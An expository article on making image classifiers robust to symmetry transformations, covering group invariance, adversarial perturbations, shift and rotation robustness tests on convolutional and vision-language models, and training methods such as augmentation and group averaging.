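# Making neural network predictions robust to symmetry transformations, and judging whether training data cover the input space

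## Inputs, symmetries and adversarial perturbations

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, that engineers set by fitting the function to examples. The most familiar kind is the image classifier, which takes a picture as input and outputs a label, such as "panda" or "7". A person can recognize a 7 anywhere on the page, on lined or plain paper, and in a grainy photocopy. Nothing in a general-purpose network ensures that its label will stay the same under such changes, and it can even misclassify a picture that looks identical to one it classifies correctly. Researchers working on robustness look for ways to keep the output the same under changes that should not matter, and to test how well those methods work.

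### A classifier as a function

MNIST, the standard small example of an image dataset, consists of handwritten digits. *THE MNIST DATABASE*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, describes 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each a grid of 28 by 28 pixels with whole-number values from 0 (white background) to 255 (black ink). Reading the pixels row by row turns an image into a vector x. The number of entries, 784, is the *ambient dimension* of the input, and the set of all vectors the network can accept is the *input space*.

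A classifier is a function f from the input space to a set of labels. *Geometric Deep Learning* (Bronstein, Bruna and colleagues, 2021) describes the fitting problem in terms of an unknown function that gives every input its true label, a finite number of labelled examples of that function, and a family of candidate functions supplied by the network, one for each setting of the weights. Training searches the family for a function that agrees with the examples. Modern networks are usually large enough to agree with all of them, and many settings of the weights may do so equally well while giving different labels to other inputs. The design of the network and the training procedure then determine which of these settings training finds.

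The smallest network that shows the behaviour at issue has two layers. A ReLU unit (for "rectified linear unit") multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. Write σ(z) = max(z, 0), and w·x for the sum of products. A two-layer ReLU network with m units is then

N(x) = u₁σ(w₁·x) + u₂σ(w₂·x) + … + uₘσ(wₘ·x)

where each wᵢ is a vector of weights as long as the input and each uᵢ is a single number. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, use exactly this form and take the label from the sign of N(x), which is enough for two classes. For ten digits a network has ten such outputs, and the largest decides. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step so as to lower a loss, a number that is large when outputs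 and labels disagree. With labels y of +1 or −1, Melamed and colleagues use the loss log(1 + e^(−yN(x))), which falls towards zero as N(x) grows in the correct direction.

Even this simple design has many weights. On MNIST, a first layer of 800 units alone needs 784 × 800 = 627,200 weights, about ten times the number of training images. LeCun and colleagues list a 2003 two-layer network of that size that misclassified 1.6 percent of the test images.

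For example, with two inputs, two units, w₁ = (1, −1), w₂ = (−1, 1) and u₁ = u₂ = 1, the formula gives N(x) = max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + max(x₂ − x₁, 0), which is the distance between x₁ and x₂. Swapping the inputs doesn't change the output, because each unit has the other's weights in reverse order.

### Groups, orbits, invariance and equivariance

A symmetry transformation, such as swapping two inputs, is a change to the input that should leave the correct answer unchanged or change it in a known way. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) explains that applying one symmetry after another gives a symmetry, and that the transformation that undoes a symmetry is also a symmetry. A set of transformations with these two properties is a *group* if it also contains the transformation that does nothing and if, in a chain of three, it makes no difference which neighbouring pair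 is combined first.

An image of four pixels, with a and b in the top row and c and d below them, can be written as the vector (a, b, c, d). A quarter turn clockwise moves a to the top right, b to the bottom right, d to the bottom left and c to the top left, so the vector becomes (c, a, d, b). A second turn gives (d, c, b, a), a third gives (b, d, a, c), and a fourth restores the original. Rotations by zero, one, two and three quarter turns form a group of four transformations. Applying any two of them in succession gives one of the four, and three quarter turns undo one.

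The *orbit* of an input x is the set of all inputs gx, where g is any transformation in the group. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (Wang, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) gives the same definition. An image with one black corner has an orbit of four images, one for each corner. A checkerboard has an orbit of two, and an evenly grey square has an orbit of one.

A function f is *invariant* under the group if

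f(gx) = f(x)

for every g in the group and every input x. In other words, f gives one answer for the whole of each orbit. The sum of the four pixels is invariant under quarter turns. A function is *equivariant* if

f(gx) = r(g)f(x)

where r(g) is the change in the output that corresponds to g. Consider a function that names the darkest corner. Turn the image clockwise and the answer moves from "top left" to "top right", a change that anyone can predict without looking at the image. Some tasks require this behaviour of the whole network. When the output is a mask that marks which pixels belong to an object, Bronstein and colleagues note, the mask has to move with the picture.

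Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which r(g) is the identity. Equivariant layers are useful even in a network whose final answer should be invariant. Cohen and Welling explain that invariant features are not enough to determine whether the features are in the right arrangement. For example, a network that has kept only the presence of a loop and a stroke, not their positions, cannot tell a 6 from a 9. The common design therefore keeps the layers equivariant and discards position in a single step near the end.

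### Why shifts in a finite frame are not quite a group

Quarter turns work exactly on a square image because every pixel lands on a pixel position. Shifts are harder to handle on a finite image, but on an infinite grid, whole-pixel shifts form a group: a shift by (n, m) followed by one by (p, q) is a shift by (n + p, m + q), and (−n, −m) undoes (n, m). Cohen and Welling therefore treat images as if they extended to infinity, which simplifies the mathematics.

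Shifting a finite image can push part of its content out of the frame, so the shift has no inverse and the group property fails. For example, an MNIST digit moved fifteen pixels to the right and then back returns with a piece missing. An appendix to *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2020) makes this point about lost values and adds that two successive rotations, each redrawn on the pixel grid, do not in general give the same image as one rotation by the combined angle. *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance* (2023) points out that a shift also brings in artificial zeros at the opposite edge, where a real camera would have shown more of the scene.

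The usual mathematical fix is to let pixels that leave at one edge of the image re-enter at the opposite edge. These circular shifts form a group, and *Optimal translational-rotational invariant dictionaries for images* (2019) combines them with quarter turns into a larger group. A 28 by 28 grid has 784 circular shifts and 3,136 combinations of a shift with a quarter turn.

The drawback of this repair is that a wrapped photograph often does not show a possible scene. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) offers a guarantee only for circular shifts, and notes that none is possible when the camera's frame moves over a scene, since the object may drop out of view. Circular shifts are still realistic for panoramic cameras, whose images wrap around, and for objects on a uniform background, where a circular shift looks just like the object moving. MNIST digits on white meet the second condition as long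 as the ink does not cross the edge. In other settings, a theorem about shifts is exact for the wrapped image but only approximate for the real one, because the two differ at the border.

### Adversarial perturbations and how to measure them

Unlike a shift, which changes many pixels without changing what an image means, an adversarial perturbation barely alters any pixel but still changes the network's answer. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the change to an image that would most increase a network's error, and found that a hardly perceptible one was enough to make the network misclassify it. The same change could also mislead a second network trained on a different part of the data, so the effect was not just an accident of one training run. The problem remains after a decade of work on defences, and *Most Convolutional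 Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes pairs of inputs that look identical to the eye but receive different labels.

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small, deliberate change δ to an input x that makes the network answer wrongly. Wang and colleagues write the condition as f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with the size of δ at most ε. *DeepFool* (2015) uses the term only for the smallest change that alters the label, and measures robustness at x by the size of that change. Both definitions compare the new answer with the network's old answer rather than the correct label, so they make sense only where the old answer was right. They also rely on a bound tight enough that a person would still give both images the same label. Whoever runs the test has to choose that bound, because there is no formula for it.

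Two measures of size are in common use. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The largest-pixel norm, also known as the infinity norm, is the biggest change in any single pixel. They can rank the same changes in opposite orders, as three cases on a 28 by 28 image show, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Change | Euclidean norm | Largest-pixel norm |
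|---|---|---|
| Every pixel changes by 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| One pixel goes from white to black | 1 | 1 |
| A black stroke, 20 pixels tall and one wide, moves sideways by one pixel | 6.3 | 1 |

A one-pixel shift that no reader would notice is a large change by either measure (last row). A network can therefore withstand every perturbation within a small bound and still fail under a shift. Perfect invariance to shifts, in turn, does not prevent a network from failing under a tiny perturbation.

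*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) gives the simplest method for making such a perturbation. The method computes how the loss responds to each pixel, then moves every pixel by the same amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) states that no pixel may change by more than ε and that every pixel must stay in its valid range. In one test of the method, a network misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent.

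A single unit illustrates why such a small change has such a large effect. Suppose all 784 of its weights have size 0.05 and ε is 0.1. If each pixel changes by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the contributions add, and the sum w·x rises by 0.1 × 0.05 × 784 = 3.92. If the signs of the pixel changes are random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical change in w·x is about 0.14. Matching the signs to the weights therefore makes the effect 28 times as large, a factor equal to the square root of the number of pixels.

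### How little of the input space the examples occupy

Each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image can take 256 values, so there are 256^784 possible images, or about 10^1888. The training set has 60,000 images, written by about 250 people. Symmetry does little to narrow this gap. Even if a network were invariant to all 3,136 combinations of circular shifts and quarter turns, more than 10^1884 orbits would remain.

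Yet classifiers trained on those 60,000 images do very well on new digits. The lowest test error that LeCun and colleagues list is 0.23 percent, or 23 images in 10,000, from a committee of 35 networks in 2012. Almost all of the 10^1888 possible images look like static, and handwriting occupies a tiny part of the space. That part is the *data manifold*, the lower-dimensional region on or near which real examples lie. An *off-manifold direction* is a direction in the input space in which the examples do not vary. For example, *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) observes that the framing of MNIST digits keeps the border of each image free of ink, so darkening a corner pixel moves the image off the manifold. The weights that multiply that pixel do not affect any output on the training data, so the data leave them undetermined.

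Melamed and colleagues model the manifold as a flat subspace and treat every direction perpendicular to it as off-manifold. To see how well this model fits real images, they looked for the directions in which MNIST varies most. Out of 784 directions, the top 86 account for 90 percent of the variance and the top 153 for 95 percent. The flat model is an approximation, since a little variation remains in the other directions. Estimates that allow for a curved manifold give the digits a far lower dimension than these figures.

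Misclassifying an image after an off-manifold perturbation is a particularly clear failure, because a change at right angles to all the data brings a 3, for example, no closer to any real 8. A wrong answer could be excusable if the change had turned the 3 partway into an 8. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) reviews several earlier studies that concluded that adversarial examples typically leave the manifold, though their experiments used synthetic data and small image sets. A test set drawn from the same source as the training set does not reveal these failures, because its images lie near the same manifold.

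Building or judging such a classifier raises three questions. Can a designer build in invariance that holds along the whole orbit of every input, not just for the tested cases? Can any set of examples cover all the inputs, or at least those that will occur in use, and how would anyone check? If a network does well on both counts, what weakness remains in the directions where its data never varied?

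## Choosing the transformations and measuring whether predictions survive them

To build invariance into a classifier f, or to test for it, we first have to specify which transformations should leave the label unchanged. A handwritten 6 tilted by 10 degrees is still a 6, but turned by 180 degrees it becomes a 9, so a specification for rotation has to include a range of angles. The specification requires f(t(x)) = f(x) only for transformations t in that range and for x in a stated set of starting images.

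The set of starting images matters because small rotations add up. Suppose a network kept its label under every rotation of up to 30 degrees, for every input. An upright 6 would keep its label after a 30-degree turn. The turned image is itself an input, so it would keep the label after another 30 degrees, and after six turns the network would call a 9 a 6. Rotations of up to 30 degrees do not form a group, since two of them can make 60, so requiring invariance to them for all inputs means requiring invariance to every rotation. Anyone specifying a limited range must therefore state that it applies to upright digits, each turned once.

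### Who decides whether the label survives

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) leaves the decision to an *oracle*, usually a person, whose label counts as the true one. A change to an input is a *nuisance* change if the oracle's label stays the same, and a *semantic* change if the label differs. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) also allows the oracle to reject an input as impossible to label, which is useful for a digit turned so far that readers cannot agree whether it is a 6 or a 9.

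Asking people to check every transformed image is impractical, so testers usually pick a range in advance and assume that transformations within it preserve labels. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) used rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to about 10 percent of the image size, or 3 pixels on an MNIST digit and 24 on a photograph 299 pixels wide. They wanted the altered images to look similar to the originals, but concede that visual similarity is extraordinarily difficult to define rigorously. Resolution also matters, because even mild changes often ruin small images. *Beyond Lp Norms*, by Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang, avoided small images for this reason when testing 24 kinds of change, including blur, snow and fog.

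The right range also depends on the task. A vision-language model answers written questions about an image. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) point out in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* that rotating the image should not affect the answer to "Is there an elephant in the room?" but could affect the answer to "Is the ball on the left blue?" For questions like the second, the designer needs equivariance or has to leave them out of the test.

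### When the permitted range is too wide

A network is *excessively invariant* if its output stays the same under a change that alters the true label. The extreme case is a classifier that gives every input the same label, which passes any test of invariance but is useless. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) uses this example and adds a more realistic one, a digit classifier that first turns every pixel darker than mid-grey to black and every other pixel to white. If the original pixels are close to pure black or white, this step removes a change of 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 1, so the classifier withstands such changes very well. But the step also removes a pale grey stroke, so if adding that stroke turns a 1 into a 4, the network receives the same image for both digits and can't tell them apart.

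The 2018 paper shows that ordinary networks are also excessively invariant. It uses an invertible network, whose input can be reconstructed exactly from its output. The output vector is as long as the input, and its first 1,000 entries are scores for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The classifier ignores the rest. Jacobsen and colleagues combined the class scores from one photograph with the ignored entries from another, then ran the network backwards to get a new image. The result looked like the second photograph but had exactly the class scores of the first. Poor training does not explain this, since the network's error rate of 29.5 percent was similar to that of a standard network of the time. A search on a conventional, non-invertible network also produced images with unrelated content and nearly identical scores.

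They explain that the usual training loss encourages a network to find some features that predict the labels, but not to use all the features that a person would. However, these altered photographs differ greatly from the originals. Tramèr and colleagues observe that without a limit on the size of the change, the attack is trivial, because any 3 that a network misreads as an 8 would count as an altered 8. They therefore looked for changes that alter the correct label but stay within the bounds that robust networks are supposed to withstand.

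Their automated method starts from a test digit, say an 8. It slightly rotates and shifts the training images that carry other labels, then picks the one closest to the 8, perhaps a 3. One version of the attack limits the number of altered pixels. It divides the difference between the two images into clusters of pixels and applies only some clusters, so that the 8 becomes a 3 with as few alterations as possible. Another version limits how much any single pixel may change. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

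Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unmodified. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70 percent of the labellers agreed on a new digit. When the number of changed pixels was limited, 55 of 100 automatic alterations succeeded, with an average of about 26 of 784 pixels changed. When every pixel could change by up to 0.3, 21 of 100 succeeded, and when the limit was 0.4, 37 did. Of the handmade images with the 0.4 limit, 88 percent succeeded.

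The researchers showed the successful images to several networks and counted how often each network's label matched people's new label. On the images with few altered pixels, an undefended network agreed with people 80 percent of the time, and a network trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel agreed 56 percent of the time. On the images altered by up to 0.3 per pixel, the undefended network agreed 33 percent of the time and the trained one never did. These percentages come from small counts, but the ordering held across all the defended networks in the comparison.

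A mathematical guarantee does not help if the bound includes changes that turn one digit into another. One network in the study came with a proof that it labels at least 87 percent of the MNIST test images correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The proof is valid, but it treats the original label as correct even where people read a different digit. On the 100 automatic alterations within that bound, the network's answers matched the original labels 96 percent of the time but matched the labels people gave the altered images only 63 percent of the time. On the handmade alterations, it agreed with people 12 percent of the time, close to guessing among ten digits.

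Adjusting a bound on Euclidean distance cannot separate changes that preserve an image's true label from changes that alter it. Tramèr and colleagues show two altered versions of a goldfinch photograph at the same Euclidean distance from the original, one with random noise that nobody would notice and one with a pineapple in place of the bird. Any bound that includes the noisy image also includes the pineapple. To avoid this, a different distance measure would have to place each image closer to every image with the same true label than to any image with a different one. Such a measure would make it possible to classify any image perfectly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour, so finding it is as hard as solving the classification task.

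A tester can keep the bound below the smallest change known to alter a label, and add test cases in which the label should change. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training made the defended networks agree with people more often, though at large bounds they still did worse than the undefended one. All the measurements come from MNIST, where networks can withstand changes big enough to alter the correct label. For photographs, Tramèr and colleagues argue from examples, because no network at the time could withstand changes of comparable size.

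### Consistency and worst-case accuracy

Once the range is fixed, a test still needs a score. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, define two. Let T(x, Δ) be the image x after a shift Δ. *Consistency* is the probability that

f(T(x, Δ)) = f(x)

when both the image and the shift are random. *Adversarial robustness* is the share of images for which the equation holds for every permitted shift, so an opponent who may choose the shift cannot change the answer. It can never exceed consistency.

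Both scores compare the network's predictions only with each other, so a classifier that always gives the same label gets 100 percent on each. *Worst-case accuracy* is the share of images whose true label the network still predicts under the most damaging change in the permitted set. Ordinary accuracy and the share of images with stable labels give only a range for it. For example, if a network labels 84 of 100 unshifted images correctly and keeps its label under every shift on 93 of the 100, its worst-case accuracy is between 77 and 84 percent. It is 77 percent if the 7 unstable images are all among those the network gets right, and 84 percent if they are all among those it gets wrong.

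Random and worst-case scores can differ widely. An image has eight one-pixel shifts, counting the diagonals. If each shift independently changes the prediction on 2 percent of images, the prediction for an image stays the same under all eight with probability 0.98⁸, or about 0.85. Consistency under a random shift is 98 percent, but about 15 percent of images have at least one shift that changes the prediction. That second figure depends on the assumption of independence. It would be only 2 percent if the same images failed under every shift, and 16 percent if no image failed under more than one.

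### One-pixel shifts and small rotations, 2017–2018

The early tests used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position of the image. When the image moves, the filter responses should move with it, so many engineers expected the networks' predictions to be insensitive to shifts. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested six such networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They applied one imperceptible change to each photograph, without searching for a damaging one, and checked whether the top label stayed the same.

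They made the change in four ways. In the first, they cropped a square from the photograph, then cropped it again with the frame moved one pixel diagonally. In the second, they shrank the photograph, placed it on a black canvas and moved it by one pixel. The third replaced the black with a smooth continuation of the picture, and the fourth left the picture in place and enlarged it by one pixel. The chance that the top label changed reached about 30 percent in the worst combinations. For two standard designs, VGG16 and ResNet50, it was between 5 and 14 percent with moved frames and between 11 and 29 percent on the black canvas. Copies of the same design from two software packages differed by a factor of two or more in some of these tests, so a result for one trained network may not hold for others of the same design.

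Azulay and Weiss trace the failures to two causes. One is that most convolutional networks keep only every second response in some layers to save computation. After several such layers, the network's responses to a shifted and an unshifted image are certain to match exactly only if the shift is a multiple of the layers' combined step, both horizontally and vertically. In one of the networks that step is about 60 pixels, so only about one shift in 3,600 meets this condition.

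The other cause is the training data. Photographers tend to centre their subjects. For example, nearly all the Tibetan terriers in ImageNet are close-ups of a face in the middle of the frame. Training on random crops teaches a network to tolerate shifts, but mainly in pictures like the ones it was trained on. When a test photograph closely resembled its ten nearest training images, a one-pixel shift almost never changed the predicted label. For the least typical photographs, the chance of a change approached 30 percent, even though the test used the same kind of cropping as the training.

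Engstrom and colleagues added the search for the worst case. Each of their transformations rotates the image about its centre and then shifts it horizontally and vertically, so three numbers describe it. This let them try a grid of 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 combinations on every image. A similar grid would be far too large for perturbations that set hundreds of pixels separately. They compared the grid with a single random transformation, the worst of ten random ones, and a gradient search, which repeatedly adjusts the three numbers to raise the network's loss. The percentages below are accuracies under each method. CIFAR-10 is a set of colour images, 32 pixels square, in ten classes.

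| Dataset | Unmodified | One random | Worst of ten | Gradient search | Worst on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3 | 94.2 | 73.3 | 79.8 | 26.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6 | 60.9 | 20.1 | 62.7 | 2.8 |
| ImageNet | 76.0 | 63.4 | 47.8 | 63.1 | 31.4 |

On MNIST, the model appears nearly robust under the random test, but the grid search finds a combination of angle and position that causes an error for almost three in four digits. Gradient search, the standard method for finding harmful pixel perturbations, is less effective here than trying ten random combinations, because the loss has many separate peaks as the angle and position vary and the search stops on a low one. For a single photograph, the angles that cause errors often lie in scattered intervals, so a model that is correct at 10 and 20 degrees may still be wrong at 15. The grid can also miss these intervals, so its figures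 are upper limits on the true worst-case accuracy. Ruling out missed errors requires a proof that covers the whole range of angles.

Robustness to pixel perturbations was nearly unrelated to robustness to the transformations in the grid. An MNIST network trained against worst-case pixel changes scored 1.2 percent on the grid, compared with 26 percent for the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of training raised the grid score from 2.8 to 6.0 percent but lowered accuracy on unmodified images by 12 points. When the researchers combined both kinds of attack, the drop in accuracy was roughly the sum of the drops from each attack alone. Engstrom and colleagues call the two kinds of robustness "largely orthogonal", so a specification that covers only one leaves the other untested.

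The pattern extends beyond shifts and rotations. Sehwag and colleagues tested an ImageNet network on 24 types of change, using the worst of 50 random settings for each. Its accuracy fell from 68.4 percent to an average of 21.4 percent. The network was trained without augmentation, which makes it more vulnerable than most networks in use.

### Cyclic shifts against camera shifts

By 2024 engineers had two ways to make networks robust to shifts. They could train on huge, varied image collections, or redesign the network so that shifts provably leave its output unchanged. Shifman and Weiss tested both against the shift that occurs when a real camera turns slightly, in which one column of pixels leaves the frame, a new one enters on the opposite side, and the rest move over. They scaled each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels, cropped it to 224 by 224, and moved the crop window. They used 1,000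 ImageNet photographs in which the main object stays inside every possible crop, so cropping out the object cannot cause a failure.

They also checked whether the label changed and whether the representation still matched the same picture. The representation is the several hundred to about two thousand numbers that a network computes before it assigns a label, and other software often takes it as input. They used it to find the most similar picture among 1,300 images of the same class, and checked whether the photograph still retrieved that picture after being shifted. This nearest-neighbour test is strict because when two candidates are almost equally similar, a tiny change in the representation can swap them without affecting the label.

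OpenCLIP and DINOv2 represent the first remedy. OpenCLIP was trained on two billion pairs of images and captions, and DINOv2 was trained without labels on a very large image collection. The alias-free network from *Alias-Free Convnets* represents the second remedy. Each cell of the table gives two percentages, the first for shifts of up to one pixel and the second for shifts of up to nine.

| Network | Same label, random shift | Same label, every shift | Same neighbour, random shift | Same neighbour, every shift |
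|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 97.6 / 95.9 | 93.5 / 84.2 | 84.8 / 74.8 | 62.4 / 26.9 |
| OpenCLIP | 94.4 / 90.5 | 85.4 / 65.3 | 82.0 / 70.3 | 57.0 / 22.2 |
| Alias-free | 99.1 / 96.6 | 97.3 / 87.7 | 96.5 / 87.8 | 89.8 / 55.0 |

For DINOv2, a random one-pixel shift changes the label on 2.4 percent of trials. If those changes were independent across the eight shifts, about 18 percent of the photographs would change label under at least one shift. Only 6.5 percent do, so the changes are concentrated in a minority of photographs. The representation is much less stable than the label, since at least one one-pixel shift changes the nearest neighbour for nearly four in ten photographs.

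Scale alone brought no clear gain. ConvNeXt-L, a large conventional network trained only on ImageNet, kept its label under every one-pixel shift on 94.4 percent of the photographs, slightly more than DINOv2. The alias-free network did best in every column of the table, though its accuracy on unmodified images was 74.9 percent, against 84.1 percent for DINOv2. Its output never changes under cyclic (circular) shifts, but this guarantee does not extend to camera shifts, because even a one-pixel horizontal shift replaces one of the image's 224 columns. A one-pixel camera shift in at least one direction changes the network's label on 2.7 percent of the photographs and its nearest neighbour on 10.2 percent. Shifman and Weiss also propose a remedy, which selects a crop in a repeatable way before the network runs.

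### Ways in which a test misleads

Testing with cyclic shifts can overestimate or underestimate a network's robustness to real camera movement. A network built for cyclic shifts gets a perfect score. The shift also creates a seam where the image's left edge meets its right, which may change the predictions of a network that would have handled real camera movement. Taking shifted crops from a larger image avoids both problems, if one is available.

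Padding can also distort the results. A rotated or shifted picture leaves empty areas in the frame, and filling them with black creates sharp edges that may be absent from the training data. This filling blends into the uniform background of MNIST images, but not into photographs. When Azulay and Weiss placed shrunken photographs on black, part of the higher failure rate came from the unfamiliar size of the objects. A one-pixel change altered the label about 10 percent of the time for pictures close to the expected size, and about 30 percent of the time for pictures of about 100 pixels. Rotation can also push useful content out of the frame. Engstrom and colleagues tested whether this explained the errors by retraining on ImageNet photographs with a black margin wide enough to lose nothing. Worst-case accuracy on the grid was still only 15.4 percent, against 73.6 percent on unrotated images.

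Most rotations and changes of scale also put pixels between grid positions, and software then fills the grid by averaging neighbouring values, which blurs fine detail. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) note in *Same Answer, Different Representations* that many apparently harmless geometric changes alter an image's fine detail in this way after resizing and interpolation. The label may therefore change because of the blur. Whole-pixel shifts and quarter turns avoid this problem because they only move values around. For other angles, a tester can rotate the image and then rotate it back. If the label then differs from the original, resampling or lost corners caused the change, since the object is upright again.

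Automatic resizing can also change the size of the shift. The model LLaVA-1.5 shrinks its input to 336 by 336 pixels, so a four-pixel shift in a photograph 1,024 pixels wide becomes a shift of 1.3 pixels in the resized image. A test report should give the size of the shift in both the original and resized images.

Random sampling is probably the most common reason people overestimate robustness, as the table from Engstrom and colleagues shows. It estimates how often the network will fail if changes in use are as random as those in the test, but not how many images have some damaging change within the range. A search that fails to find a damaging change doesn't establish that number either.

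### Vision-language models in 2025 and 2026

More recent tests examine vision-language models. Rosenfeld and colleagues gave each image 27 variants, including eight horizontal cyclic shifts of 4 to 16 pixels, rotations of 30 degrees in each direction, and a reduction to 90 percent of the original size. All the questions had short fixed answers, such as yes or no. In one example, a model answers "yes" when asked whether a picture contains two monarch butterflies, but "no" after the picture is shifted by two pixels. The model's stated probability also jumps, so the answer did not flip because it was already near 50 percent.

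Wani and colleagues ran a similar test on newer open models in February 2026. They scored the answer options by probability, which removes the randomness of generated text. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the answer changed and, after the slash, the percentage of images with at least one change. Each image had only one trial of plain size reduction, so the two percentages for it are the same.

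| Model | Test by | Shifts | Rotations | Reduction in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Rosenfeld and colleagues | 6 / 17 | 8 / 17 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | Rosenfeld and colleagues | 8 / 19 | 8 / 15 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Rosenfeld and colleagues | 7 / 17 | 8 / 16 | 6 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Wani and colleagues | 6 / 17 | 12 / 17 | 8 |

The figures are very similar across models of very different size and origin, though the last row uses a different set of questions and the two commercial models answered questions on only 560 images. Some of the changed answers after rotation may be legitimate, because the benchmark behind the first three rows contains questions whose correct answer can depend on orientation, such as "Is the squirrel climbing up?" Changed answers after a shift are harder to justify, although a cyclic shift does leave a seam in the image. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash have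 since had several successors, which neither group tested.

Studies disagree on whether larger models are less sensitive to changes to the input. In tests by Wani and colleagues, larger models were more accurate but at least as sensitive. In measurements by Rosenfeld and colleagues, the smaller of two Qwen2.5-VL models changed its answer under at least one of the 27 variants on 52 percent of the images, and the larger one on 36 percent. But this compares only one pair of models, and the variants include written instructions pasted over the image as well as geometric changes.

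Overall accuracy can stay almost the same even when many individual answers change. In the test of Qwen3-VL-2B, shifts turned 694 correct answers into wrong ones and 618 wrong answers into correct ones, so the number of correct answers fell by only 76. A tester therefore has to compare answers image by image. This comparison is useful even without labels, because Rosenfeld and colleagues found that answers that stay the same under every variant are much more likely to be correct, and that the stability of small open models on a question helps predict whether a large commercial model will answer it correctly.

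## Building in invariance to shifts, rotations and changes of scale

After choosing the range of transformations, a developer can change the training data, the network's layers, or the input image. The methods differ in what they guarantee and in whether they require extra computation during training or every time the network is used.

### Training on transformed copies

Data augmentation is the usual starting point, because it works with any network and any transformation that software can apply. At each training step, a program replaces an image with a randomly transformed copy and keeps the label, or changes the label to match if the task needs equivariance. Augmentation does not slow down the trained network. But it does not guarantee invariance, since training only lowers the average loss on the copies it used. Each additional type of transformation also multiplies the number of possible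 copies. Engstrom and colleagues used a test grid with 775 combinations of angle and position, and testing each at ten sizes would require 7,750 copies per image.

Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, changed the recipe in two ways. They drew ten random copies of each image and trained on the most damaging one, and they added a penalty for disagreement between the copy and the original. For an image x with label y and a chosen copy x′, training then minimizes

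loss(f(x′), y) + λD(f(x′), f(x))

where f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, D measures how far apart two such lists are, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Depending on the variant, the most damaging copy is the one with the highest loss or the one with the greatest disagreement. The penalty matters even when both labels are right. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 on the original and 0.55 on the copy, the penalty pulls the two together.

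They tested with the same grid. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers. Each cell gives accuracy on unmodified images followed by worst-case accuracy on the grid, in percent, averaged over five training runs.

| Training of an ordinary network | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, without rotations | 92.1 / 9.5 | 95.5 / 18.9 |
| One random copy | 89.9 / 58.3 | 94.0 / 82.6 |
| One random copy, with penalty | 89.5 / 73.2 | 96.2 / 90.9 |
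| Worst of ten copies | 91.8 / 71.2 | 96.0 / 90.4 |
| Worst of ten copies, with penalty | 90.4 / 77.5 | 96.1 / 92.7 |

Adding the penalty to a single random copy worked about as well as searching through ten copies without it, and took much less computation. Searching through twenty copies instead of ten roughly tripled the training time and gained little. The comparison is slightly biased towards the penalty, because Yang and colleagues chose λ by its score on the test grid. The best network in the table still misclassifies more than a fifth of the CIFAR-10 images under at least one combination of rotation and shift.

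### Why robust and standard accuracy need not conflict

Yang and colleagues prove that training against a group of transformations need not lower accuracy on unmodified images, as training against small pixel changes usually does. Suppose that every image belongs to exactly one set of transformed versions of itself, and that all images in a set have the same true label. The best answer for one image is then the best answer for the whole set. A function that always gives this answer is as accurate as possible on unmodified images, and transforming an image within its set cannot lower the function's accuracy.

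Small pixel changes lack this structure because an image can be within a distance ε of both a 3 and an 8, and it would then need two labels. Rotations of up to 30 degrees have a similar problem, since several in a row can turn a 6 into a 9. The proof therefore uses only the versions of an image that occur in the data, with a technical assumption ensuring that the sets of versions for different images don't overlap.

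The theorem also assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent every invariant function. SVHN fits the theorem's setting fairly well because its house numbers appear at many tilts. Worst-of-ten training with a penalty raised ordinary accuracy on SVHN from 95.5 to 96.1 percent, but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 92.1 to 90.4 percent. Ordinary accuracy is therefore likely to drop slightly when the original data contain few tilted images.

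### Averaging over a group

Averaging makes any network exactly invariant under a finite group, even a network that someone else has already trained. If the group has |G| transformations, the averaged network is

F(x) = (1/|G|) × the sum of f(gx) over every g in the group.

Replacing x with hx, where h is in the group, changes the terms from f(gx) to f(ghx). As g runs through the group, gh does too, so the sum has the same terms in a different order and F(hx) = F(x).

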